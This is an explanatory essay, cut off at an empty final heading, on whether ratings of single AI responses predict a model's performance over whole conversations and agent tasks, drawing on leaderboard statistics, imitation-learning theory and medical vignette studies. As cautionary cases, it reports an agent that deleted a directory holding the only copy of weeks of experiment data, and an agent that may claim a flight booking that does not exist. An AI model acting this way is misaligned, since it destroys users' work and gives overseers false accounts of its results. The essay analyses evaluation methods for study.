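# Do ratings of single AI responses predict how a model behaves over whole conversations and tasks?

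## What a snapshot judgment is and what it is asked to predict

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies release new models every few weeks, so people need ways to work out which are better. A common method is to show a judge a prompt (the text a user typed) and one response from each of two models, then ask which response is better. The judge may be a paid worker, a member of the public or another language model.

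A snapshot judgment is a rating of one model response, or a choice between two, that a judge makes without seeing what follows from it. Choosing the better of two responses to the same prompt is called a pairwise rating. Most people who consult these ratings want to know how the model will perform over an afternoon of questions or when it does a piece of work by itself. Whether the ratings predict this is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as prediction.

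The best-known collection of pairwise ratings comes from Arena, a free public website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how a visitor types any prompt and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one of them, or presses "tie" or "both are bad", and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over marks out of ten because they saw no way to get so many different people to grade by the same standard. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had counted 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for its text leaderboard alone.

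### From votes to a score

To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians devised in the 1950s for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives each competitor a single number, its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, the probability that a judge prefers A's response is

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where exp(a) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. Suppose that A has strength 1, B has 0 and a third model, C, has −1. Then A beats B with probability 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or 73%, and B beats C equally often. For A against C the formula gives 2.718 / (2.718 + 0.368), or 88%, even if no judge ever saw those two together. In practice the analyst works backwards: the votes come first, and a computer searches for the strengths that would have made those votes most probable.

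Each probability depends only on the difference between two models' strengths, so adding 10 to the strengths of all three models above changes none of the probabilities. A Bradley-Terry score therefore has no natural zero. It shows how often judges prefer A's responses to another model's, but not whether A's responses are any good. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses Arena's fourth button, "both are bad", to draw this distinction. A voter who presses it is making an absolute judgment that neither answer meets their own standard of what is acceptable. A vote for the left or right answer is a relative judgment, and it would be the same whether both answers were excellent or both were poor.

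The formula also gives each model a single score, whether the prompt asked for a poem or a database query. Analysts can relax this restriction by adding terms. Arena's *FAQ* mentions one such extension, "style control", which separates the effect of an answer's presentation from the strength of the model.

A small gap in score means that voters only slightly prefer one model to the other. In November 2026 the top two models on the text leaderboard, both from Google, scored 1,527 and 1,520. Arena's scores appear to follow the Elo scale used in chess, on which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. On that scale, a 7-point lead means that voters would prefer the first model about 51 times in 100. The leader would beat the fifteenth-place model, which scored 1,493, about 55 times in 100. Arena also prints a "rank spread" next to each rank, which is the range of places the model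 could hold given the statistical uncertainty in all the scores.

### Where the scores go

Buyers pick models from public leaderboards, as Chen and colleagues point out, and providers watch user ratings for signs that a new version is worse. Ratings also inform decisions before a release, since companies can put unreleased models on Arena under codenames, and Arena tells visitors that their votes can influence "which models move forward". Some companies also run their own comparisons. In the first half of November 2025, xAI sent a growing share of its live traffic to early builds of a new model and ran blind pairwise tests on that traffic. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the new model won 64.78% of comparisons with the old one, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry strength difference of about 0.61.

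Developers also train models on these judgments, usually through a reward model, a second model (often itself a language model) that learns from a large set of pairwise ratings to score any response. This training also uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but the strength now belongs to one response to one prompt, and the reward model is trained to give the preferred response in each pair the higher score. The developer then uses that score as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error that makes highly rewarded responses more likely. Some reward models don't learn from a fixed set of votes. For Grok 4.1, xAI had strong reasoning models assess responses for qualities such as style and helpfulness, which can't be checked automatically. Either way, judgments of single responses can affect what a model does in the middle of a long task that no judge has seen.

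### Turns, agents, trajectories and outcomes

A turn is one user message and the model's reply. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web search or a command line, through surrounding software called a harness. The model calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step until it stops. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* emphasises that a test of an agent tests the model and the harness together. A model that writes the better paragraph may therefore still do worse as an agent if its harness is poor.

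The trajectory is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one conversation or agent task. The outcome is what the trajectory led to. Anthropic illustrates the difference with an agent that books flights. The agent may end the trajectory by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A judge who sees only the closing message cannot tell whether it is true, and may well give a false one full marks if it is courteous and clear. Outside software, the outcome can be harder to look up. It may be a correct decision the user later made, or a harm discovered weeks later.

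In the Arena data that Chiang and colleagues analysed, which run to January 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes concerned a single exchange. But real trajectories can be long. Over one week, sessions on the agent service that Arena has since added averaged about 16.5 tool calls.

### How a snapshot differs from use

The owner of a small firm might ask a model why the payroll spreadsheet gives wrong totals. The model replies with a tidy list of likely causes, and a judge votes for it over another model's list. That vote differs from a correct payroll in four ways.

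One difference is that a conversation contains many responses. The owner tries the first suggestion, reports that it failed, pastes in a formula and asks again. By the tenth reply, an early wrong guess may have sent the work in the wrong direction, or the model may have noticed and corrected it. How much a good first reply contributes to a good outcome depends on which of these happens more often, and working that out is partly a mathematical problem.

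In ordinary use, a model responds to a conversation in which it wrote the earlier replies itself, including any errors and half-kept promises. Testers who want every model to face the same situation often supply earlier turns recorded from another conversation instead. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't test how a model handles its own earlier mistakes. The source of the earlier turns can also affect the vote. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into contests in which two randomly drawn models reply to the conversation so far. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns had an advantage in these votes, and that Arena added a term to the Bradley-Terry formula to remove it. Perhaps a reply in a familiar style seems to voters like a smoother continuation.

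Judges also differ in whether they took part in the exchange or only read it. The firm's owner, who took part, knows what the question meant and which fixes have already failed, while an onlooker has to guess. But ten turns of confident explanation may have persuaded the owner of something a fresh reader would doubt. Arena's voters fall in between, because they write the prompt themselves but may not really need the answer.

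Finally, the snapshot judge decides at once. The owner finds out on payday.

A method can remove some of these differences and leave others. Arena's leaderboard for agents, which opened in June 2026, uses signals from whole sessions instead of pairwise votes. These include whether the user pressed "approve" or "disapprove" at the end of a task and how the agent recovered from failed commands. Such a score covers many responses, the agent's own history and the view of someone who took part in the session, but the user still presses "approve" or "disapprove" before the later consequences of the work are known.

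Medicine and survey research faced the same problem long before language models existed. Researchers in both fields use vignettes, which are short written cases, to ask doctors or survey respondents what they would do. They had to check whether those answers matched what people did with real patients or real choices, and their evidence helps set expectations for AI.

### Four things that "predict" can mean

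The strictest sense of "predict" requires level agreement, which means that two measures give the same score. For example, a model with 90% good responses would also complete 90% of its tasks. Rank agreement is a much weaker requirement, since the two measures only have to put the models in the same order. The invented figures below have rank agreement without level agreement.

| Model | Single responses that a judge rates as good | Whole tasks that the model completes |
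|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 62% |
| B | 88% | 31% |
| C | 79% | 24% |

Both columns put A first, B second and C third. Anyone who read the first column as a forecast of the second would nonetheless be badly wrong about every model. They would be wrong about the distances too: the judge's ratings make A and B look like near equals with C trailing, whereas on whole tasks A stands alone and B is not far from C. A buyer who chose the cheaper B because it was "only three points behind" would have made an expensive mistake with a perfectly correct ranking in hand. (The first column has to contain pass-or-fail ratings. A Bradley-Terry score is not a percentage of anything, so it cannot agree in level with a success rate until somebody works out how to convert one into the other.)

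Researchers usually measure how closely two rankings agree by counting pairs of models. Remeli and Hardt (2026) use two standard measures in *Correct Looks Better*. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Kendall's distance is (1 − tau) / 2, which is the share of pairs in opposite orders. The table has three pairs, all in the same order, so tau is 1 and the distance is 0. If C completed 35% of tasks, it would overtake B, one of the three pairs would reverse, and the distance would be one third.

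A ranking based on single responses can also predict success at longer tasks without measuring what causes that success. Suppose that judges favour well-organised prose, that success at debugging comes from rereading error messages, and that larger models happen to do both better. The ranking by judges' votes will then agree with the ranking by debugging success, which may be all a buyer needs. But a developer who trains on the votes needs the qualities that win votes to also cause success at debugging, because training strengthens whatever wins votes. In this example, training would improve the organisation of the prose but not the debugging, and the two rankings would agree less.

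Rare failures are a separate problem because a small sample will usually miss them. If an agent deletes files the user wanted to keep in one session out of 10,000, a team that reads 500 sessions has about a 5% chance of seeing even one case, while a service that handles a million sessions a day will produce about a hundred of them daily. Pairwise votes are especially poor at registering such failures because a vote doesn't record how much worse the losing response was. Deleting the files counts as one lost comparison, the same as a clumsy sentence would. A model can therefore deserve to lead a leaderboard on average quality and still be a poor choice for work that puts a user's files at risk.

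## Theory: when good single responses add up to a good trajectory, and when they do not

A snapshot score and a success rate are both averages, and most of the difference between them comes from what each one averages over.

Let h stand for a history, meaning everything in a conversation or task so far, and y for a model's response to it. A judge gives the response a rating, r(h, y). Testers start from a fixed set of histories, most of them single prompts, so the snapshot score of model A is

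S(A) = average of r(h, y), with h from the fixed set and y written by A

Pairwise votes replace the rating with a comparison, but the model still has no influence on the histories. A user cares about something else:

J(A) = average final outcome of the trajectories that A produces

The outcome might be 1 if the payroll is correct and 0 if it isn't. This average covers A's own histories, which may differ from any other model's by the third turn.

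### The performance-difference lemma

To compare S with J, one has to divide the credit for an outcome among the responses that led to it. Reinforcement learning has a standard way to do this. Suppose a conversation has reached history h, someone inserts a response y, and model A then handles every remaining turn. Let Q_A(h, y) be the average final outcome. Let V_A(h) be the average final outcome when A writes the response to h as well. The advantage of y is

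Q_A(h, y) − V_A(h)

This is how much the final outcome gains or loses, on average, when y takes the place of A's usual response.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that advantages add up exactly. For a second model B and trajectories of T turns, the performance-difference lemma is

J(B) − J(A) = sum over turns 1 to T of the average of Q_A(h, y) − V_A(h), with h and y from B's trajectories

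B's lead over A is therefore the total advantage of B's responses, turn by turn, in the situations that B gets itself into. (Kakade and Langford treated tasks with no fixed end, in which later rewards count for less. The version for a fixed number of turns appears in a proof by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.)

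The proof replaces model A with model B one turn at a time. In a ten-turn conversation, A first handles every turn. Then B takes the first turn and A the other nine, then B takes the first two, and so on until B has all ten. Each step changes the model at only one turn, and the average change in the outcome is, by definition, the advantage of B's response at that turn. The ten changes add up to the total difference in average outcome between A and B.

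Snapshot ratings could therefore replace ratings of whole trajectories if judges scored each response by its effect on the final outcome, and did so on histories that the model itself had produced. A leaderboard could even use one reference model as A, measure every other model's advantages relative to it, and rank the models in the exact order of their final outcomes.

Kakade and Langford point out that a policy may have little left to gain in the situations it usually reaches but much to gain in those it rarely reaches, a problem they call "measure mismatch". Similarly, testers who have model B respond to histories produced by model A may never see the situations in which B does badly.

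### Three sources of error

A pairwise judge compares two responses to the same history, and so does the lemma, because V_A(h) is just the average of Q_A over A's own responses. This makes it possible to split the error in a snapshot comparison into parts. For any way of scoring responses, let D be B's average score minus A's when both respond to the same histories. Let r* be the rating that the same judge would give with every relevant fact in hand. If all the scores use a common scale, the outcome gap per turn, (J(B) − J(A)) / T, equals the snapshot gap S(B) − S(A) plus these terms:

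| Source of error | Term |
|---|---|
| Different histories | D(r) on B's histories − D(r) on the fixed set |
| Facts the judge cannot see | D(r*) − D(r), both on B's histories |
| Later consequence against immediate appeal | D(Q_A) − D(r*), both on B's histories |

The terms can have opposite signs, so a snapshot score may predict outcomes well because two large errors happen to cancel. If one of the errors then shrinks, the score may stop predicting outcomes.

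In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. They took conversations in which five models had received a task in pieces, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", replayed the same user messages and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 2,973 conversations, so the earlier replies had done a little harm on average, but the harm was uneven. Li and colleagues also picked 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement raised the score. Some of these would have improved on any rerun, but a control on one model found a further gain from the edit itself. Because the user messages stayed fixed,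 the experiment leaves out the effect of users reacting differently to different replies, which could well be larger.

Facts that the judge can't see matter most when damage goes unnoticed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The benchmark counted the run as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute. A judge who saw only that step would consider it a reasonable response to a full disk.

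Showing a model judge the whole trajectory does not make it reliable. Rahman and colleagues gave six leading models complete records of agent runs and asked them to find the first mistake. The best of them found it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Human annotators agreed fairly well on where it was (Cohen's kappa was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). So people can judge single steps in context, but they need to read the whole record patiently.

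Human judges give some weight to later consequences. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) contrasts two clips of a fast car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it scrapes the wall but escapes a crash. A judge who adds up the events so far should prefer the first clip, since nothing bad has happened in it, but most people would probably choose the second. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) reports that real human preferences are better described by a model in which people compare each decision with the best one available than by one in which they add up immediate rewards.

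This is encouraging, because a comparison with the best available decision is close to an advantage. But in that comparison the best possible player takes over afterwards, whereas in Q_A model A does. A judge might therefore admire a bold plan to rebuild the payroll spreadsheet even though the model can't carry it out. Few people can also foresee the effects of a slightly wrong formula as easily as they can see that a car heading for a wall will crash.

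### Guess or ask

Suppose a user tells an assistant to "remove the duplicates" from a customer list. Half of the users who type this want to remove identical rows, and half want one row per customer. One assistant guesses and returns a finished list, which is right for 50% of users. If half of the others notice the problem and get it fixed, the final success rate is 75%. A second assistant asks which kind of duplicate the user means and succeeds for 95% of users. The rest answer carelessly or give up.

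In the lemma's terms, the question has a Q of 0.95 and the guess a Q of 0.75. But in a vote after the first turn, the half of the users whose reading matched the guess would see a finished list next to a question, and most would presumably vote for the list. The guessing assistant would then need only a small share of the remaining votes to win. A paid rater with no list of their own may not notice the ambiguity.

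Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that models often presume one reading of an ambiguous request because raters who see only one turn may prefer "complete but presumptuous answers" to clarifying questions. They did not test this with human raters. To look one turn ahead, they simulated users who answered each question, and labelled the first responses by whether the conversation ended with the answer the user wanted. Three small models trained on these labels matched users' expected answers better than models trained on ordinary labels, by 4 to 5 points on a standard accuracy measure (F1).

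The result of this example depends on its numbers. If users caught 90% of wrong guesses, guessing would also succeed 95% of the time, and it would save half the users a turn. Guessing would also reach 95% if 90% of users meant the same thing by "duplicates" and half of the wrong guesses were caught. The 95% for asking also assumes that the assistant uses the user's reply well. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) places the main bottleneck in the answer after the clarification. If asking leads to success less than 75% of the time, the raters who preferred the guess were right.

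Some training methods already try to account for how a response affects the rest of the conversation. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) trains on comparisons between entire conversations, because the long-term effect of one response may not be apparent at the time. The method in *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) is closer to the lemma because the model generates its own conversations and learns from differences in Q between possible continuations.

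### How small errors compound

The best-known warning about fixed histories comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded choices. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, considered a program that departs from the expert's choice with probability ε, measured in situations from the expert's own runs. That is a snapshot test on replayed history. If each step of a task can cost between 0 and 1, they proved that the program's total cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as

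T² × ε

With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, this comes to 25 steps' worth of loss, whereas multiplying the error rate by the number of steps gives only half a step's worth.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why the expected loss can grow roughly with the square of a task's length. If the error rate per step is ε, the probability that the first error falls on step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the program is completely lost from then on, it loses that step and every remaining step. A longer task therefore gives it more chances to get lost and more steps to lose when it does. At a 1% error rate, the expected loss is 0.53 steps in a 10-step task and 1.97 steps in a 20-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

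This is a worst case, and what rules it out is recovery. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell show that if one wrong action adds at most u to the remaining cost, assuming the expert takes over afterwards, the excess is at most

u × T × ε

Suppose an expert could always recover from an error by losing three steps. The bound for 50 steps and a 1% error rate then falls from 25 to 1.5. But ε must now be measured on the program's own histories. A program that keeps making errors after the first one will have a higher ε on those histories than it had on the expert's.

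Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that quadratic growth isn't inevitable either. The loss from plain copying grows only linearly with length if the training objective is suitable, the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, and the program uses one set of parameters for all steps. This result concerns how well a program can learn from a given number of expert runs, so it doesn't help a tester who has only an average error rate on someone else's histories. Foster and colleagues note that the bound on total loss derived from that average can't be tightened in general, and that a task with three states is enough to prove it.

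Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, extend the argument to dialogue. Their bound on the outcome gap between two models adds up how much the models' responses differ at each turn, weighting each difference by the number of turns left. In a ten-turn conversation, the same difference counts ten times as much in the first response as in the last. This gives some support to concentrating on first responses when testing. But the bound does not distinguish improvements from mistakes, so it limits how far apart two models' outcomes can be without showing which model does better. Wang, Yuan and colleagues also derive a bound of the same form for simulated users who behave differently from real ones.

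### Fifty steps, one point apart

Suppose judges find 98% of model A's steps acceptable and 99% of model B's. If errors are independent and nobody can repair them, the chance of a flawless run of 50 steps is

0.98^50 = 36% for A, and 0.99^50 = 61% for B

A one-point gap per step has become a 25-point gap per run. The per-step scores still rank the models correctly, provided the testers can detect the gap. With a thousand ratings of each model, a one-point gap at this level would typically fall just short of conventional statistical significance.

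Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call this calculation "only a baseline", and both of its assumptions deserve suspicion.

If errors are not assumed to be independent, per-step ratings can't show which of two models will complete more flawless runs. Suppose each run has 50 steps and model A averages one error per run. If every run contained exactly one error, A would never complete a flawless run. If all the errors fell in 2% of runs, with an error at every step, 98% of its runs would be flawless. Model B averages half an error per run, so anywhere from 50% to 99% of its runs could be flawless. Either model could therefore have a large lead with the same per-step ratings.

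Real errors cluster. In the 2,518 runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. If A's errors became 12 times more likely after an error, while its overall error rate stayed at 2%, its share of flawless runs would rise from 36% to about 44%, which is still below B's share if B's errors are independent. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that some of the clustering occurs because harder tasks produce more errors in a run. But some of it comes from one error causing another, since in an experiment they cite, planting errors in a model's history lowered its later accuracy.

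Repair can make a bigger difference, because a run doesn't have to be flawless to succeed. Suppose A repairs 70% of its errors and B only 20%. The chance that a run of 50 steps ends with no unrepaired error is then 74% for A and 67% for B, so A is the better choice even though its individual steps are worse. Wang, Wen and colleagues make a similar point with a model in which a run can be clean, contaminated or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. With no repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance of repair at each contaminated step, about 60% survive. A test on clean histories would give the same score to the agent that can repair and the one that can't.

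Models recover from only some of their mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) counted 201 errors by agents in web tasks and found that the agents corrected 66 of them (33%), though the rate varied between models. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B recovered from 19% of its wrong steps. Rahman and colleagues instead measured how many runs with a mistake still solved the task, and found that 30.5% did. They also found that recovery depended heavily on the setting. Software agents often overlooked their own mistakes but recovered because the environment reported errors, whereas computer-use agents noticed mistakes but stayed stuck. Because the repair rate depends on the environment as well as the model, a tester can't determine it from the model's responses to isolated prompts.

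It is less clear whether repair rates differ enough between models to reverse a ranking. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5 initially answered 66% of questions correctly and then corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a much stronger model initially answered 94% correctly and corrected only 16.7% of its errors. At those rates, GPT-3.5 would still be wrong on about 25% of questions, against 5% for the stronger model. These are old models answering single questions, without the feedback that an agent gets from its environment. Still, a reversal through repair probably requires two models whose step ratings are already close, as they often are at the top of a leaderboard.

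### Prentice's condition

Medicine has a formal test for when an early measurement can stand in for the result that matters. Drug trials often measure blood pressure or tumour size because heart attacks and deaths take years to accumulate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict requirement for such a substitute: once one knows its value, the true outcome must no longer depend on which treatment the patient received. For AI models, the condition is

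P(outcome | snapshot rating, model) = P(outcome | snapshot rating)

If judges give a response by A and a response by B the same rating, the two responses must be equally likely to lead to success. The rating must also be related to success, because an unrelated rating could meet the first condition and still be useless.

The condition has a consequence that is easy to check. Suppose each task gets one rating, good or bad. Under Prentice's condition, tasks with a good rating succeed at some rate p1 and tasks with a bad rating at some rate p0, whichever model did them. If a share s of a model's ratings are good, its success rate is

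s × p1 + (1 − s) × p0

Two models' success rates can then differ by no more than their snapshot scores do, and as long as p1 is higher than p0, the better-rated model always succeeds more often. Prentice's condition thus guarantees rank agreement but not level agreement. If two models' success rates differ by more than their ratings, the condition has failed. The invented models A and B in the earlier table violate it, because their ratings differ by 3 points and their success rates by 31.

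Prentice worried mainly about treatments that affect the outcome in ways the substitute does not capture. A cancer drug, for example, may shrink tumours but kill patients through its side effects. The agent that deleted the experiment did harm of this kind, because a judge's rating of that step would not have reflected the loss.

He also stressed that a substitute is valid only for particular comparisons. Blood pressure may work for comparing two drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to work for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Likewise, a snapshot score might be a fair guide for comparing two versions of one chat model but a poor one for comparing a chat model with a model trained for long agent tasks, because those two may differ in ways that don't show in any single response. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) observe that the condition is hard to verify even for a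 fixed comparison. Checking it requires data on the true outcomes, which the substitute was meant to replace.

The assumption that good single responses add up to a good trajectory is most plausible for requests that are short, self-contained and easy to check. For example, a user asks for a regular expression that matches British postcodes, and the judge runs it on a list of postcodes to see whether it works. The conversation has one turn, so the model has no earlier replies to deal with, and the response is nearly the whole outcome. If the test prompts also resemble those of real users, all three sources of error are close to zero.

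Even short requests can fail the condition. A question about whether two medicines are safe to take together needs only one reply, but a lay judge can't tell a correct answer from a confident wrong one. Whether a response to "Delete the old log files" is good depends on what else is in the folder. For a week of work on a company's accounts, the condition would hold only if two models with equally well-rated first replies were equally good at noticing on Wednesday a mistake they made on Monday.

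## Written cases against real practice in medicine

Counting recoveries is a poor way to measure how well doctors treat patients. Most coughs clear up whatever the doctor does, and a doctor with a good reputation may attract the sickest patients. Researchers therefore usually check whether the doctor took the right steps during a visit, such as asking about fever, ordering an X-ray or not prescribing a harmful drug. They have three main ways to check this.

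Researchers use three methods to measure how many of the recommended steps a doctor takes. The first is to give the doctor a written vignette. In the more careful versions, the doctor gets only some of the facts at the start and has to ask a question or order a test to receive a scripted answer. The second is to send a standardized patient, a trained actor who visits the clinic unannounced, presents the symptoms of a set case and fills in a checklist of the doctor's actions straight after the visit. The third is record abstraction, in which a trained reader ticks off the steps that appear in the doctor's notes on a visit. If researchers use the same cases and checklist throughout, all three methods give a score in the same unit, the percentage of recommended steps that the doctor took.

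A vignette can cover a whole consultation, so it tests more than a snapshot judgment does, but in both cases the doctor's answer has no consequences. A visit from an actor posing as a patient tests what the doctor does when the patient seems real. It still can't measure the outcome, because the actor has no illness to recover from.

### The American comparisons

John Peabody, a physician and researcher, led two studies that compared the three methods. The first, *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000), tested 20 doctors drawn at random from the 98 who had agreed to take part at two Veterans Affairs clinics, which treat former US soldiers. The team scored each doctor on eight cases, using reports from actors posing as patients, the records of the actors' visits, and vignettes that matched the actors' cases exactly. The doctors took 76.2% of the recommended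 steps according to the actors' reports, 71.0% according to the vignettes and 65.6% according to the records.

Peabody, Luck and colleagues (2004), in *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes*, repeated the comparison with 116 doctors at four sites, two of them private medical centres. The scores were 73% with actors, 68% in vignettes and 63% in records. The pattern was the same for every disease, for simple and complex cases, and for junior and senior doctors.

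Medical records are a weak measure of how doctors practice because they are often incomplete or wrong. According to UCSF's *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004), another study by Peabody found that records were inaccurate about the doctor's diagnosis 43% of the time and correctly noted a second illness in only 27% of cases. So doctors' own notes from real visits can be a worse guide to their practice than their answers to a hypothetical question.

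These studies found level agreement to within about five points, though doctors unexpectedly did slightly more for the actors than they described in the vignettes. The first study also found some rank agreement, because vignette scores differed between sites and levels of training in the directions the researchers expected. But these results are all group averages. If half the doctors did 20 points better with actors than on paper and the other half did 10 points worse, the average gap would still be five points, and the ranking of individual doctors could be badly wrong. The 2000 paper recommended vignettes for measuring the care given by "a group of physicians". By 2004, according to UCSF, Peabody considered them a very precise way to measure an individual doctor's strengths and weaknesses, which is a much stronger claim than the averages can support.

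Peabody's team developed the method it tested, and vignettes of this kind are now a commercial product. They belong to QURE Healthcare, according to *Randomized prospective trial to detect and distinguish between medication nonadherence, drug-drug interactions*, and several of that trial's researchers are affiliated with the company. TRC Healthcare's promotional page *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes* presents the 2004 study as validation of QURE's vignettes. The companion page on the 2000 study, *Virtual Patient Simulation Validation Studies*, gives the sample as "over 100 physicians", but the comparison covered 20. A Veterans Affairs grant paid for the 2004 study, and commercial use doesn't make its numbers wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at what other teams found.

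### How far to trust the actors

The comparisons treat the actors' reports as the truth about what the doctor did. Luck and Peabody (2002), in *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice*, checked such reports by hiding audio recorders on the actors. They obtained 40 usable recordings, and an independent reader scored the transcripts with the same checklist. The actors had ticked 95% of the steps that the doctor took according to the transcripts (the sensitivity) and left blank 85% of those the doctor hadn't taken (the specificity). The check excluded 287 physical examination items that could be seen but not heard.

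The actors scored the doctors too generously, probably because they were told to give them the benefit of the doubt. The line that Luck and Peabody fitted to the 40 visits predicts an actor's score of 72.5% for a doctor who took 70% of the steps according to the recording. That 2.5-point gap could explain about half of the five-point difference between actors and vignettes.

More worryingly, doctors reported detecting the actor in 27 of the 40 recorded visits. All the doctors had consented to such visits, so they knew an actor might come. They appear to be the same doctors as in the 2004 sample, since both papers report that 144 of 163 doctors consented. A doctor who suspects that the patient has a checklist is taking a test, as with a vignette, and the two scores should then be close. How much this inflated the agreement depends on how early in the visit the doctors suspected the actor and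 whether they changed what they did.

### A Dutch test of individual doctors

Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues (1991), in *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?*, sent actors playing patients with four different complaints to family doctors in the Netherlands. The doctors did not detect any of the actors in 156 visits. Five months later, 34 of the doctors came to the medical school and saw the same four cases, played by different actors, in rooms set up as consulting rooms. The researchers asked them to do their best and put them under no time pressure. This exam was much closer to real practice than any written case.

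In the exam, the doctors took 72% of the steps that national standards called obligatory, but in their own surgeries they took only 55%. Exam scores also didn't predict how the doctors ranked in practice. The correlation between exam and practice scores was −0.04 when every action was counted, including optional and superfluous ones, and 0.00 for obligatory steps alone, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

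Rethans and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between exam and practice when they scored efficiency per minute, which is the share of a doctor's actions that were obligatory, divided by consultation length. They concluded that an exam can predict practice if the score takes efficiency and time into account. That conclusion seems too strong, because the correlation was close to zero for efficiency alone and 0.49 for time alone. The exam seems mainly to have identified the doctors who work quickly.

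The sample was small enough that a true correlation of about 0.3 could have produced a result of −0.04 by chance. Also, one of the four cases was a diabetes check-up, which the doctors said they would normally spread over several visits. Without that case, the correlation between total scores was 0.29, which is still too weak to be used to choose between two doctors.

### The know-do gap

Studies in poorer countries have found much larger gaps between what health workers describe and what they do, which researchers call the "know-do gap". Das and Hammer (2004), in *Strained Mercy*, gave five vignettes to 205 medical providers in Delhi, with and without medical degrees, and placed observers in their clinics for a day. Half of the providers asked about fever when a vignette described a baby with diarrhoea, but 28% did so with real diarrhoea patients. For viral sore throat, the share asking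 about fever fell from 58% to 16%. The average vignette took 15 minutes, while the average real consultation lasted 3.8 minutes and included about three questions.

Some of this gap could come from differences between the real patients and the patient in the vignette. The presence of observers probably made it smaller, since people tend to take more care when someone is watching. Studies with actors avoid differences between patients by keeping the case the same.

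*The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care for Childhood Diarrhea* (Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues, 2015) compared how 340 practitioners in rural Bihar, India, responded to a hypothetical case, or vignette, and to an actor who visited them with the same case. Of these practitioners, 80% had no formal medical degree. In both, a father asked for help with his two-year-old son, who had diarrhoea and was not present. The right treatment is oral rehydration salts, a cheap mixture that prevents dehydration. In the vignette, 72.4% of practitioners offered the salts, usually with drugs the child didn't need, but only 17.4% offered them to the actor. The share who prescribed potentially harmful drugs without the salts rose from 20.9% in the vignette to 71.9% with the actor. The visits lasted 1.6 minutes on average.

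For pneumonia, the same study found almost no gap. In the vignette, 11.8% of practitioners prescribed treatment without antibiotics, and 14.8% did so with the actor. Care was poor by both measures. Vignettes can therefore match the level of real practice for one illness but not another, even when the practitioners come from the same villages and answer the same interviewers. Mohanan and colleagues suggest that practitioners considered pneumonia more serious and made more effort.

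Studies outside Bihar found the same pattern. In *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, village and township doctors managed 81% of vignette cases correctly, 45 percentage points more than with actors. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* reports a 62-point gap in Delhi in the use of chest X-rays or sputum tests. According to *Know-do gaps in the clinical management of childhood illness*, health workers in Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria would follow the guidelines on dehydration 38 to 47 points more often if they applied what they knew.

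But providers sometimes do better with real patients than on vignettes. In *The know-do gap in sick child care in Ethiopia*, providers knew 39% of the recommended steps and carried out 34%, a gap about as small as in the American results. But individual scores were poorly correlated, and about a third of the providers did better in practice than on the test. In *What do health workers in Timor-Leste want, know and do?*, health workers scored 59% for treatment in vignettes and 74% with real patients, perhaps because the written cases were harder than the usual ones. A tester therefore can't correct a vignette score by subtracting a standard amount.

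### What practice adds

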